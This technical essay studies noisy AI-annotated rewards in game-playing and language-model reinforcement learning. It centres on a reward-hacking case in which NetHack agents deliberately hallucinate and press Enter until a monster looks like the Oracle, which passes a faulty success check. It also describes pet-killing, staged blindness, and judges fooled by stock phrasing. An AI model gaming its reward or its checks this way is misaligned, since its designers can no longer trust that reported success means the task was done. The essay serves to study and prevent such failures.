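ONI's repeat discount limits the total reward from the door message to 1.2 per episode. Differently worded captions that share a mistake are a larger danger, because ONI counts each one separately. Fifty such captions could produce a total reward of up to 60 per episode.

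As the agent learns to seek out rewarded events, it encounters false positives more often and false negatives less often. False negatives can still do harm, because the event the agent neglects may be the one the task requires.

### When helpful events are rare

An annotator with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% is right 95% of the time. But if only 1% of observations are helpful, most of the rewards it hands out are wrong. Over 10,000 steps:

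| | Steps | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 100 | 95 |
| Unhelpful | 9,900 | 495 |

Of the 590 rewards, 495 are false, or 84%. To bring that share down to half, the FPR would have to fall below 1%.

If the errors are random, the agent learns more slowly but can still learn, because a helpful observation still earns, on average, 19 times as much reward as an unhelpful one. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the random errors alone make the total reward vary with a standard deviation of about 7. An agent that doubles its helpful events from 10 to 20 gains 9 on average, which is hard to see in a single episode but clear after a few dozen. If the errors are tied to particular captions, more episodes don't help, because the agent receives the false rewards as consistently as the true ones.

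Blank screens in NetHack reduce the share of false rewards if the annotator labels the blank caption correctly. If 8,500 of the 10,000 steps are blank, an FPR of 5% on the 1,400 unhelpful messages produces 70 false rewards beside the 95 true ones, so 42% of the rewards are false.

### A bound on the harm

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that false positives are worse than false negatives. Their agents follow a written walkthrough and receive a reward based on how closely the game's images match the current instruction, as measured by a vision-language model.

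Their theoretical argument uses a 2021 result by Cheng and colleagues and treats the extra reward as a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of the reward still obtainable from state $s$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the true value under the best policy. A false positive makes the goal look closer than it is, so $h(s)>V^*(s)$, while a false negative makes $h(s)$ too low. The agent trains on an altered task in which a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far it relies on the heuristic. The best value in that task is $\tilde V^*$.

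The gap between the best policy and the agent's policy splits into two parts. One, the regret, measures how far the agent is from solving the altered task. The other, the bias, comes from the heuristic and satisfies

$$\text{bias}\le(1-\lambda)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right).$$

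Underestimates along the best policy's path increase the first sum, and overestimates along the agent's own path increase the second. The agent can therefore increase the second sum by steering towards states that the heuristic overrates, which is the same feedback as in the closed-door example.

The second sum can't be positive if the heuristic is "pessimistic", meaning that in every state

$$h(s)\le\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big).$$

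A single overestimate can break this condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives may slow learning because they loosen the bound, while false negatives maintain it.

The mathematics doesn't fully support the conclusion, because an upper bound limits how bad the result can be but doesn't determine how bad it is. If one repair costs at most £100 and another at most £1,000, the second may still turn out cheaper. The bound also gives no information about how many training steps an agent needs, because that depends on the regret, which the argument leaves out.

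False negatives aren't as innocent in this analysis as the conclusion suggests, either. Each one increases the first sum. An isolated one can also break the pessimism condition. Suppose a state one step from the goal has a value of 1, and the state before it 0.99. If the heuristic is correct for the earlier state but 0 for the later one, the right-hand side of the condition is 0 for the earlier state, which is less than 0.99. The condition holds reliably for a heuristic that is low everywhere, but not for an accurate one with gaps. (The appendix's formula for the heuristic also multiplies $V^*$ by a factor between 0 and 1, so as printed it can never overestimate anything.)

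The difference between the two paths is still a good reason to worry about false positives, but it doesn't prove that they are worse.

### Tests with artificial errors

Huang and colleagues also built reward models with known errors, using the game's internal state. Their false-negative model rewarded the agent for reaching the walkthrough's subgoals but left out x% of them. Their false-positive model rewarded every subgoal and also gave a single reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives reduced the agents' final scores more.

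For the same x%, the comparison includes many more false positives than false negatives, because a map has far more locations than a walkthrough has subgoals. This imbalance may be realistic, since unhelpful observations do outnumber helpful ones, but it means the comparison doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

A second test used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. One of two faulty reward models gave a small reward whenever the agent came near a target, and the other rewarded the agent for following later instructions even if it had skipped earlier ones. The last column summarises total reward over training, so agents that learned faster have higher values.

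| Added to the extrinsic reward | Success rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | none succeeded |
| Correct instruction reward | 100% | 0.287 |
| RND novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| RND and correct instruction reward | 100% | 0.608 |
| RND and rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| RND and rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Both faulty models made a working agent much worse. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only RND as the case where every instruction reward is a false negative. On that reading, losing every instruction reward does the agent little harm, far less than false rewards do.

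But the agent in the first row also received no instruction rewards, and it never succeeded, whereas correct rewards alone raised success to 100%. Missing rewards did little harm only when a novelty bonus could guide the agent instead. ONI has no such bonus apart from its repeat discount, and RND didn't help on the sparse NetHack tasks, so false negatives could do much more harm there.

### Similarity rewards against a novelty bonus

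The main experiments used real vision-language models, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on expert play in each game. Pixl2R compares the latest image with the instruction, while ELLM-, a version of ELLM with a fixed list of instructions, compares a short sequence of images with it. The novelty bonus was DEIR, a stronger method related to RND. The agents played *Montezuma's Revenge*, Crafter and a Minigrid task in which they had to touch objects in several rooms in the right order. Scores summarise success across each environment's subtasks.

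| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

The similarity rewards did worse than the novelty bonus in every environment, and worse than no added reward at all, though in *Montezuma's Revenge* the differences are tiny. Combining them with DEIR didn't solve the problem. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R to DEIR reduced the score from 55.5 to 17.3.

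The Crafter results are the weakest evidence about wrong judgements, because the walkthrough itself was a handicap. It led towards mining a diamond and had no instructions for dealing with a zombie attack, so even a perfect judge of such instructions could have held the agent back.

The reward models looked much better on a test set than in training. In Crafter, the ELLM- model had a reported precision of 0.98, so 98% of the pairs it accepted were correct matches. That figure may be too high. The same table lists a recall, or TPR, of 0.97 and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.85. Together, these imply a precision of about 0.76.

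Even a true precision of 0.98 wouldn't ensure that most rewards are correct, because precision depends on how common successes are in the test. If half the test pairs were correct matches, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 would imply a false positive rate of 2%. With the same error rates in an environment where 1% of moments deserve a reward, two thirds of the rewards would be false. The false positive rate is probably higher in situations that the agent reaches but expert recordings don't contain. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

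### BiMI's fewer, stricter payments

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, for "binary mutual information":

$$r=\max\big(\mathbb{I}[\,s\ge\hat q\,]-f,\;0\big).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the agent's recent play and the instruction, $\hat q$ is a threshold, and $f$ is the share of steps at which the instruction passed the threshold under the previous version of the policy.

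The original reward models gave a small reward at every step until the total for one instruction reached 2. BiMI gives a single reward and moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can't keep collecting reward from the same mistake. ONI's repeat discount has a similar purpose but is less strict, since repeats still earn a small reward.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of correct pairs. It should let through at least 90% of them, which guarantees a high TPR on similar data. It doesn't guarantee a low FPR, because the calibration set contains no incorrect pairs. (The printed pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject about 90% of them. The guarantee needs the 10th percentile, and the high reported recall suggests that the experiments used something close to it.)

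The deduction $f$ lowers the reward for signals that come too often. If "climb down the ladder" passes the threshold at 30% of steps, its reward falls to 0.7. The agent is probably not climbing down ladders that often. $f$ carries over from one batch of experience to the next, unlike a count for each episode.

| Version | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
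| with single binary payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| with full BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| with single binary payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| with full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| with full BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, the binary reward produced most of the gain, and the deduction added a little more. In Crafter, the deduction lowered the score below that of the original reward models. A Crafter agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and $f$ penalizes frequent signals even when they are frequent for a good reason. ONI's repeat discount has the same weakness with repeated descents.

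The fairest comparison is with DEIR alone, since a designer could leave the similarity reward out. BiMI with DEIR did clearly better than DEIR alone in *Montezuma's Revenge* (0.267 and 0.279 against 0.174), about the same in Minigrid, and much worse in Crafter (11.0 and 13.1 against 19.7). BiMI makes a misleading reward less harmful, but adding the reward clearly helped in only one of the three environments.

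This evidence comes from similarity models, so applying it to explicit verdicts such as ONI's labels is an inference. The similarity models gave high scores to negated instructions and to steps in the wrong order. A language model that reads a message and reasons about it should make fewer mistakes of this kind, possibly far fewer. The agent should still be drawn to the errors that remain, because PPO trains it to increase its reward, whatever the source.

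### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Recent work on training language models is more reassuring. In these studies, the agent is a language model that answers a maths or programming question, and a checker accepts or rejects the answer. The training algorithm is often GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether a noisy checker only slows such training or can reverse it. They derive an equation for the probability $p$ of a wrong answer:

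$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\alpha\,\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference decides the outcome. If it is above zero, wrong answers die out and noise mainly affects how long this takes. Below zero, they take over. Experiments with artificial noise on Python tasks showed the same change of direction at zero.

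The equation treats all wrong answers alike. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, where types with above-average fitness spread. A wrong answer that the checker always accepts would have a higher expected reward than correct answers accepted 95% of the time. By that logic, it could spread even though TPR exceeds FPR on average.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of answers. At tested noise levels up to 20%, the average result was within 1 percentage point of training without noise, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

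Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses every comparison within the group, so doing it with probability $q$ multiplies the average learning signal by $1-2q$, which preserves its direction when $q < 1/2$. At the same 10% noise level, inverting results for individual answers did more damage. The best score with individual inversions was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, although some of these averages come from only two runs.

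The results were less uniform when language models replaced the tests as judges. The agent trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. The agent trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704, then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison is more an illustration than a measurement. It fits the idea that false positives tied to content are worse than random ones. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

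Cai and colleagues simulated a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky formats such as decimals. The program computed each verdict from the question and the answer's text, so the same answer to a question always got the same verdict. In both kinds of format, the checker was more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. Training still reduced the model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

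Correcting for the average error rates raised accuracy to over 31%. One correction replaces the reward with $(r-\text{FPR})/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$, which has the right expected value if errors are random. GRPO's normalisation within each group would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after that step. The corrected runs therefore also scale rewards differently, which may explain some of the gain.

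Real language model judges also did worse than a simple rule-based checker in their tests. For one small Qwen model, training on the judge's verdicts gave 27.0% accuracy, compared with 31.6% for the rules. For a Llama model, the judge's verdicts reduced accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%. An average error rate that looks tolerable in a simulation with random noise can therefore still be harmful when a real judge makes the errors.

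### One verdict for a whole task

Language model agents that operate a computer are an example closer to games, since they take many steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) had a vision-language model judge from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. They trained the agent with PPO, using this verdict (0 or 1) as the only reward in each episode.

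Training on the unmodified verdicts improved the agent in most settings. Training on corrected verdicts, with a separate agent for each operating system, improved it more. Success rose from 8.4% without training to 20.3% with corrected verdicts on the macOS benchmark, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows, and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. The average gain was 12.6 percentage points, 5.1 points more than with the unmodified verdicts.

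The correction uses Cai and colleagues' formula, with error rates estimated on separate tasks. If the errors are random, the correction can hardly change which policy is best, because it only shifts and rescales a reward the agent receives once per episode. In that case, its benefit presumably comes from making learning easier.

Giving one verdict per task makes errors less harmful in several ways. The constant in the expected reward is added once per episode instead of at every step, so it doesn't grow with the length of the episode. The agent can't return to a false reward within the same episode. Success is also more common than helpful NetHack events. If half of all attempts succeed, only 5% of the rewards from an annotator with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% are false. At the macOS agent's initial success rate of 8.4%, about 36% would be false, still far below the 84% in the example with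 1% helpful observations.

A judge that rewards the agent at every step needs a much lower false positive rate than one that rewards it only once. Systematic errors are a danger with both, because once an agent has fooled the judge, it can use the same trick in every new task. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step.

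### Errors in lookup, classification and ranking

Nobody has measured these error rates for ONI, but the methods' rules show which errors each is prone to.

Lookup mostly produces false negatives, because any caption without a label earns nothing. If the table covers the same share $\kappa$ of helpful and unhelpful observations, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both multiplied by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=10\%$, a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% become 9.5% and 0.5%. The share of rewards that are false stays the same, but there are fewer false rewards for the agent to find. Each false positive requires its own labelling mistake, so fifty similar captions will all earn false rewards only if the annotator misunderstands the whole group. False positives are permanent, so the agent can easily return to them.

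The classifier produces fewer false negatives but more false positives. It can reward killing the jackal without a label for that caption, but it can wrongly reward killing the kitten in the same way. Its mistakes come in groups of similar captions, and a repeat discount protects least against these.

Training can also remove errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, analyse reward models trained on labels whose error rate $\rho(x)$ differs from item to item. The expected training loss is

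$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{right}}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(x)\,\big(\ell_{\text{wrong}}(x)-\ell_{\text{right}}(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{right}}$ is the loss against the correct label and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss against the opposite one. If the annotator mislabels 30% of kill messages at random and the network treats them all alike, a threshold of 0.5 still gives every kill the right reward, which makes the classifier more accurate than its annotator. If the annotator mislabels 70% of them, the classifier gets them all wrong.

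A network that memorises individual labels loses the benefit and reproduces the table's errors. ONI's classifier may do this to some extent, since its outputs move close to 0 or 1. Pan and colleagues point out that noisy labels alone are generally not enough to determine how the error rate varies, and they estimate it using a small set of verified labels. Doing the same for ONI would require a NetHack player to check a sample of captions.

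True and false positive rates describe the ranking model's errors less well because its rewards differ in size. If the cut-off is barely above the blank caption's score, a dull message may get a reward of 0.05, which counts as a false positive but does little harm beside the 1.1 for a newt. A badly misjudged message could get 2.4, more than twice the reward for the newt, whereas a mistake by lookup or the classifier never gets a larger reward than a real success.

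Random errors should affect the ranking model least for common captions, because each appears in many comparisons and the fit averages over them. Rare captions appear in few comparisons, so their errors are less likely to average out, and in a sparse-reward task they may include the captions that matter most. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as Motif's bias toward longer messages.

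## How agents exploit rewards built from reasonable judgements

An agent can exploit its rewards even if the annotator's judgements are sensible. On the Oracle task, for example, Motif agents trained on the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards together succeeded in about 30% of episodes, where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. The Oracle lives on level 5 or deeper, but Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never went beyond the first level.

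### The hallucinated Oracle

The extrinsic reward in this task depends on the symbols on the map. D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, explains in the forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that the task counts as solved when the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's. Küttler and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to define new tasks in a few lines of code, and comparing symbols keeps the code short. But the map shows what the hero perceives, and a hallucinating hero sees monsters as other monsters.

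The agents learned to use this in five steps:

1. They stayed alive on the first level for thousands of steps, until a yellow mould appeared.
2. They killed the mould.
3. They ate its corpse, which made the hero hallucinate.
4. They found another monster and stayed next to it without attacking.
5. They waited while the monster's appearance kept changing, until it looked like the Oracle.

The program then detected the Oracle's symbol beside the agent and gave the reward of 50. This sequence is hard to stumble upon. According to NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* page, yellow molds are quite rare, and one can stun a hero who attacks it at close range and fails to kill it. Its corpse always causes hallucination for 200 turns.

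quiet_NaN, a commenter who knows the game well, doubted that the last step could work so often. NetHack has about 385 monster types. If each is equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in $n$ changes of appearance is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{385}\right)^n.$$

Reaching 30% takes about 137 turns next to a monster, which a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive.

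In response to the objection, one of Motif's lead authors looked at the behaviour again and replied that the agent presses "Enter", which changes the hallucinated appearances without using up a turn, so the monster never gets a chance to attack. NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination* page supports this, since appearances change whenever the screen updates, even if the player starts an action and then aborts it. A thousand key presses would give a 93% chance of seeing the Oracle, so the 30% success rate probably depends mostly on how often the agent finds a yellow mould and survives long enough to eat it.

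This also corrects the original paper, which says the agent has to survive next to a monster that may attack. The exploit is still elaborate, but its last step takes less skill than the paper suggests.

### Why neither reward led to the exploit alone

Agents trained only on the extrinsic reward never found the real Oracle or an imagined one, so PPO had no reward to learn from.

Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward never found the trick either. Motif's reward model scores only messages, so an Oracle symbol on the map earns no reward by itself. These agents could probably have learned the trick, but their reward gave them no incentive to.

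Agents trained on both rewards had the skills and the incentive. They learned survival skills from the intrinsic reward. In the score task, agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, whereas agents trained on the score alone rushed down the dungeon. An agent needs these skills to wait thousands of steps for a yellow mould.

The intrinsic reward may also have directly encouraged parts of the exploit. Motif's highest-scoring messages include several kills of weak monsters and the question "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent that had learned to kill monsters and eat their corpses would eventually eat a yellow mould.

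The extrinsic reward could then outweigh the intrinsic reward after a few lucky successes. Finding the Oracle gave a reward of 500 after scaling, as in ONI, while a new message with a normalised score of 1 gave 0.1. Before discounting, one hallucinated success therefore gave as much reward as 5,000 such messages.

Another commenter asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. A reply based on a conversation with the author said it had not. The model only compared pairs of messages, before this agent began training.

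### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each lead to aligned behaviour on their own lead to misaligned behaviour when an agent optimises them together. D'Oro suspects that similar problems could affect chat assistants, whose training often combines several rewards that may conflict.

A simpler description is that the success check was faulty and a more capable agent found the fault. As D'Oro acknowledges in the post, the extrinsic reward was "aligned" on its own only because the agent trained on it was incompetent. That agent never meaningfully optimised the reward. An agent that had learned to survive in some other way, such as by imitating human players, might have found the same exploit with the extrinsic reward alone. Training such an agent would be a good test of whether the combination matters, but the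 paper doesn't include this experiment.

The corrected task supports the simpler description. Klissarov and colleagues changed the check so that success counts only if the hero isn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still solve the task, though less often than before. The same kind of combination therefore did no visible harm once the check was right. (With the intrinsic reward alone, agents did slightly better than the baselines.)

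Sources also differ somewhat on what to call the behaviour. D'Oro calls it wireheading, because the agent manipulates its own senses. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, list wireheading separately from misspecified reward functions and from delusion boxes, which feed an agent false observations. The Oracle case resembles a delusion box, since the agent alters what it perceives and leaves the reward program untouched. It also involves a misspecified reward, because the program relied on that perception. The term *reward hacking* covers the case either way, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking.

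### The reworded prompt

The simpler description does not explain one result. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the annotator's prompt, keeping almost the same meaning, and trained new agents on the original, faulty task. These agents went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

The original prompt asks which description is most likely to "make some progress towards the goal", while the new one asks which message is most likely to "show improvement with respect to the goal". The new prompt also tells the annotator to summarise each message's meaning and obvious effect, and to comment on uncertainty. Neither prompt mentions the Oracle or hallucination.

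Such a change could affect the agent through a chain of steps:

1. The annotator chooses differently for some pairs of messages.
2. The ranking model fits these preferences, so some captions score higher and others lower.
3. The agent pursues different events early in training and learns different skills.
4. It comes across one way of passing the check before the other, and the large extrinsic reward reinforces that way.

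Klissarov and colleagues reported the wording and the behaviour, but not which preferences or scores changed in between. An annotator asked about obvious effects may be less likely to prefer a message asking whether to eat a corpse. The agent would then eat fewer corpses and hallucinate less often. Comparing the two reward models' scores for the messages that appear during the exploit would be an easy way to check this.

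On the score task, the two prompts led to about the same performance, with or without the extrinsic reward, so a designer who tested the new wording only there would have seen little difference. Klissarov and colleagues think the prompts performed similarly because many kinds of play raise the score, whereas the Oracle task defines success narrowly.

The faulty check made the exploit possible, but the intrinsic reward influenced whether the agent found it. The term "misalignment by composition" is therefore a useful warning that testing each reward separately can miss a problem. It is less convincing as the name of a new kind of failure, because the exploit needed an error already present in one of the rewards.

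### Three sources of exploitation

The Oracle exploit comes from a flawed extrinsic reward. An agent can also exploit a caption that the annotator misjudged, or an event that the annotator judged correctly but the agent can stage or repeat.

Motif's lowest-scoring messages include "Everything looks SO boring now," which was probably misjudged. The NetHack Wiki lists this as the message for the end of a hallucination, which is normally good news. Without that context, the annotator may have taken it for a complaint about a dull game. The error did little harm because Motif's cut-off turns low scores into zero. A mistakenly high score would have created a false reward that the agent could seek out.

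An agent can stage some of the events it is rewarded for, such as recovering from blindness. The message "You can see again." was among those that gained most in rank when Klissarov and colleagues' prompt favoured going down the dungeon. The judgement is sound, because recovering from blindness does help an explorer. But an agent could blind itself on purpose, for example with a blindfold, and earn the reward by taking it off.

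Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a general cause of such problems in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Sight and open doors are valuable in NetHack mainly for what they make possible, yet an annotator's reward gives the agent credit for them directly. Rewarding such steps before the goal is reached is also what makes these rewards easy to learn from.

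Killing monsters is a repeatable event, and agents exploit this by staying on the first level to raise their score. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that the score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game. Good human players often kill as few monsters as possible, because a low experience level reduces the risk of meeting dangerous monsters later.

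The choice between lookup, classification and ranking makes a difference mainly for misjudged captions:

| Source | Lookup | Classifier with a threshold | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed extrinsic reward | leaves the flaw in place | leaves the flaw in place | leaves the flaw in place |
| Misjudged caption | limits the error to one caption, which a person can correct | can spread the error, though a higher threshold removes doubtful rewards | can give the caption more reward than a real success |
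| Staged or repeated event | pays the full label | pays in full at any sensible threshold | pays according to the score |

Raising the threshold doesn't prevent staging, because the classifier correctly assigns the caption a high probability of being helpful. If that probability is 0.96, a threshold of 0.95 would still reward the agent for killing a newt, even if it had waited beside the stairs for an hour to do so. Ranking gives minor events smaller rewards, which may make them less worth staging, but it can also make highly ranked events more attractive to stage. The repeat discount reduces repetition more than any of the three methods, but only if the caption stays the same.

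### What a caption leaves out

An annotator that reads only captions can't tell how an event came about. If two histories $h$ and $h'$ end with the same caption $c$, the reward before any repeat discount is

$$r^{\text{int}}(h)=r^{\text{int}}(h')=f(c),$$

where $f$ is the stored label, the classifier's output or the ranking model's score. "You can see again." earns the same whether a monster or the agent itself caused the blindness. A better language model wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in its prompt.

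The messages that NetHack would normally print during the Oracle exploit show how little an annotator could notice:

| Step | Likely message | What the annotator could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the mould | "You kill the yellow mold!" | a successful fight |
| Starting to eat | a question about eating the corpse | food is available |
| Finishing the corpse | "Oh wow! Great stuff!" | something good, perhaps |
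| Pressing "Enter" | probably blank | nothing |
| Seeing the false Oracle | probably blank | nothing |

Each judgement would be reasonable on its own. The false Oracle exists only on the map, and the word "Hallu", which shows that the hero is hallucinating, appears at the bottom of the screen, not in the message.

In NetHack, hallucination can also make captions false. According to the NetHack Wiki, it replaces monsters' names in the game's messages, sometimes with names of monsters that don't exist. A hallucinating agent that killed ten newts could produce ten different kill messages. A classifier that recognised the words "You kill the" might give each a reward of 1, for a total of 10, whereas ten identical messages would total 1.2 after the repeat discount. Lookup would reward only names already in its table. Nobody has reported an agent doing this.

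A designer could add the hero's condition and some recent history to the annotator's input. *MaestroMotif* partly does this by comparing the current state with the state 100 steps earlier. That comparison would show that an agent had stayed on the same level, but it probably wouldn't link a monster's appearance to a corpse eaten much earlier. Even an annotator that recognised the exploit could only withhold the intrinsic reward. The agent would still have a strong incentive to continue, because it could get 500 from the faulty check.

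### Checking more than the score

Klissarov and colleagues discovered the exploit by looking at what their successful agents did. Küttler and colleagues had provided a dashboard for this purpose, which replays recorded games at any speed and displays the agent's actions and the game's events.

Other checks compare several measures of behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues measured kills, experience, gold, depth and length of life, and counted how often agents killed their own pet. Agents trained on the game score killed it in 99.4% of episodes, because doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking points later. Agents trained on Motif's intrinsic reward alone killed it in 33.4% of episodes, though the rate varied widely between runs (±25 percentage points). These agents also scored higher, so the difference would not have been visible from the score. The rate may have stayed well above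 zero because Motif's cut-off removes any penalty for harming the pet.

Listing the highest- and lowest-scoring messages, as Klissarov and colleagues did, can reveal misjudged captions before training begins, but not a flaw in the extrinsic reward. For the Oracle task, recording the dungeon level at the moment of success would have raised suspicion, because the real Oracle is never on level 1.
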